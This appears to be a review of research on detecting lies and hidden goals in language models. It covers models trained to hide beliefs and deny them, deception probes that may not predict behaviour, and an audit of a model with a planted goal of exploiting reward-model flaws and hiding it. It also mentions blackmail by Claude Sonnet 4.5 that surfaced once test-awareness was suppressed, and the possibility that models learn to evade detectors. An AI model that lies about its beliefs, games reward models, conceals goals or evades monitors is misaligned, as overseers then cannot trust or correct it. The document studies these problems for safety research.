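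Lies a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on request. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.50. Two probes and a third detector based on the model's answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models were asked to tell, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies they were trained to tell. The most successful probe examined activations at the model's answer to "Did you lie?" It still scored 0.85 when instructions, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender,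 so training was probably what made the trained lies harder to detect.

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other tools. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) mentions a similar gap in an earlier benchmark, where only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected lies about hazardous knowledge.

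### Readable before it affects behavior

A probe may detect the right information in a part of the activations that the model doesn't use. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined how this changes during pretraining, using six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or a strong prior expectation.

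For each model and stage, Xun measured three things:

- how well a probe could read the correct answer from the activations
- how well the model's own output scores distinguished correct from incorrect answers
- how much the output changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, compared with random directions of the same size

The probes scored at least 0.99 from step 1,000 on, in every model. The outputs took much longer to improve. In the largest model, their score rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last stage. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It made answers worse in four early cases and better in one. About two of the 48 would fall outside the normal range by chance, so these five are weak evidence of an effect.

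In most of these models, the representations became readable but never causal, although the title describes them as becoming causal later. During training, the component along the probe's direction grew by a factor of up to 57, while the effect of the edit stayed tiny. A smaller study of two OLMo-2 models found a weaker version of the same pattern.

The result applies only to the directions that probes find. Other edits do change behavior, such as those made with the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probes also worked almost perfectly after less than 1 percent of training, so they may have relied on something close to the wording of the prompts. In the three largest models, the measurements were too noisy to detect even an effect the size of the largest one in the study.

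Xun concludes that probes are better suited to monitoring models than to controlling them. That is reasonable, since a probe can be useful even if changing what it measures doesn't change the model's behavior. But a monitor for deception has to predict what the model will do. If the output doesn't depend on what the probe measures, the reading could stay normal while the behavior changes. Ying and colleagues found a related problem in a smaller Llama model. The general truth direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while most of the specialized directions helped.

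### Looking for a planted goal

Even a perfect lie detector might not reveal every goal, because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, a model could probably have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a goal in a model to practice looking for goals directly.

Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during post-training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these supposed flaws and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models,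 not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three with access to its parameters and training data found the goal. They used features extracted from the model's activations, prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. The experiment shows that access helped, but not that activations alone would have been enough, because every successful team also had the training data.

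In later tests, the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation. What it wrote there often revealed what it had learned to hide as the Assistant, so the concealment, at least, was specific to the Assistant character.

Finding an unknown goal would be harder. The teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers could tell them whether they had found it. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model has no hidden goal or the methods missed it. The training data also described the planted goal in plain English. A goal learned from rewards, like running to the end of a CoinRun level, might not appear in any document, and it might involve concepts people have no words for.

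Test cases are also easier because researchers must be able to verify them. To show that a model is lying, they must first show what it believes, so they can only use beliefs that some method already detects. Cooney and colleagues also didn't train their models to evade the detectors. A model might learn to do this if developers penalized it whenever a probe detected a lie.

The best comparable result on a released model is narrower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had representations of being tested that nobody had planted, and suppressing them exposed some blackmail that the ordinary test had missed. These representations concern what the model recognized about its situation, and the experiment didn't identify a goal behind the blackmail.
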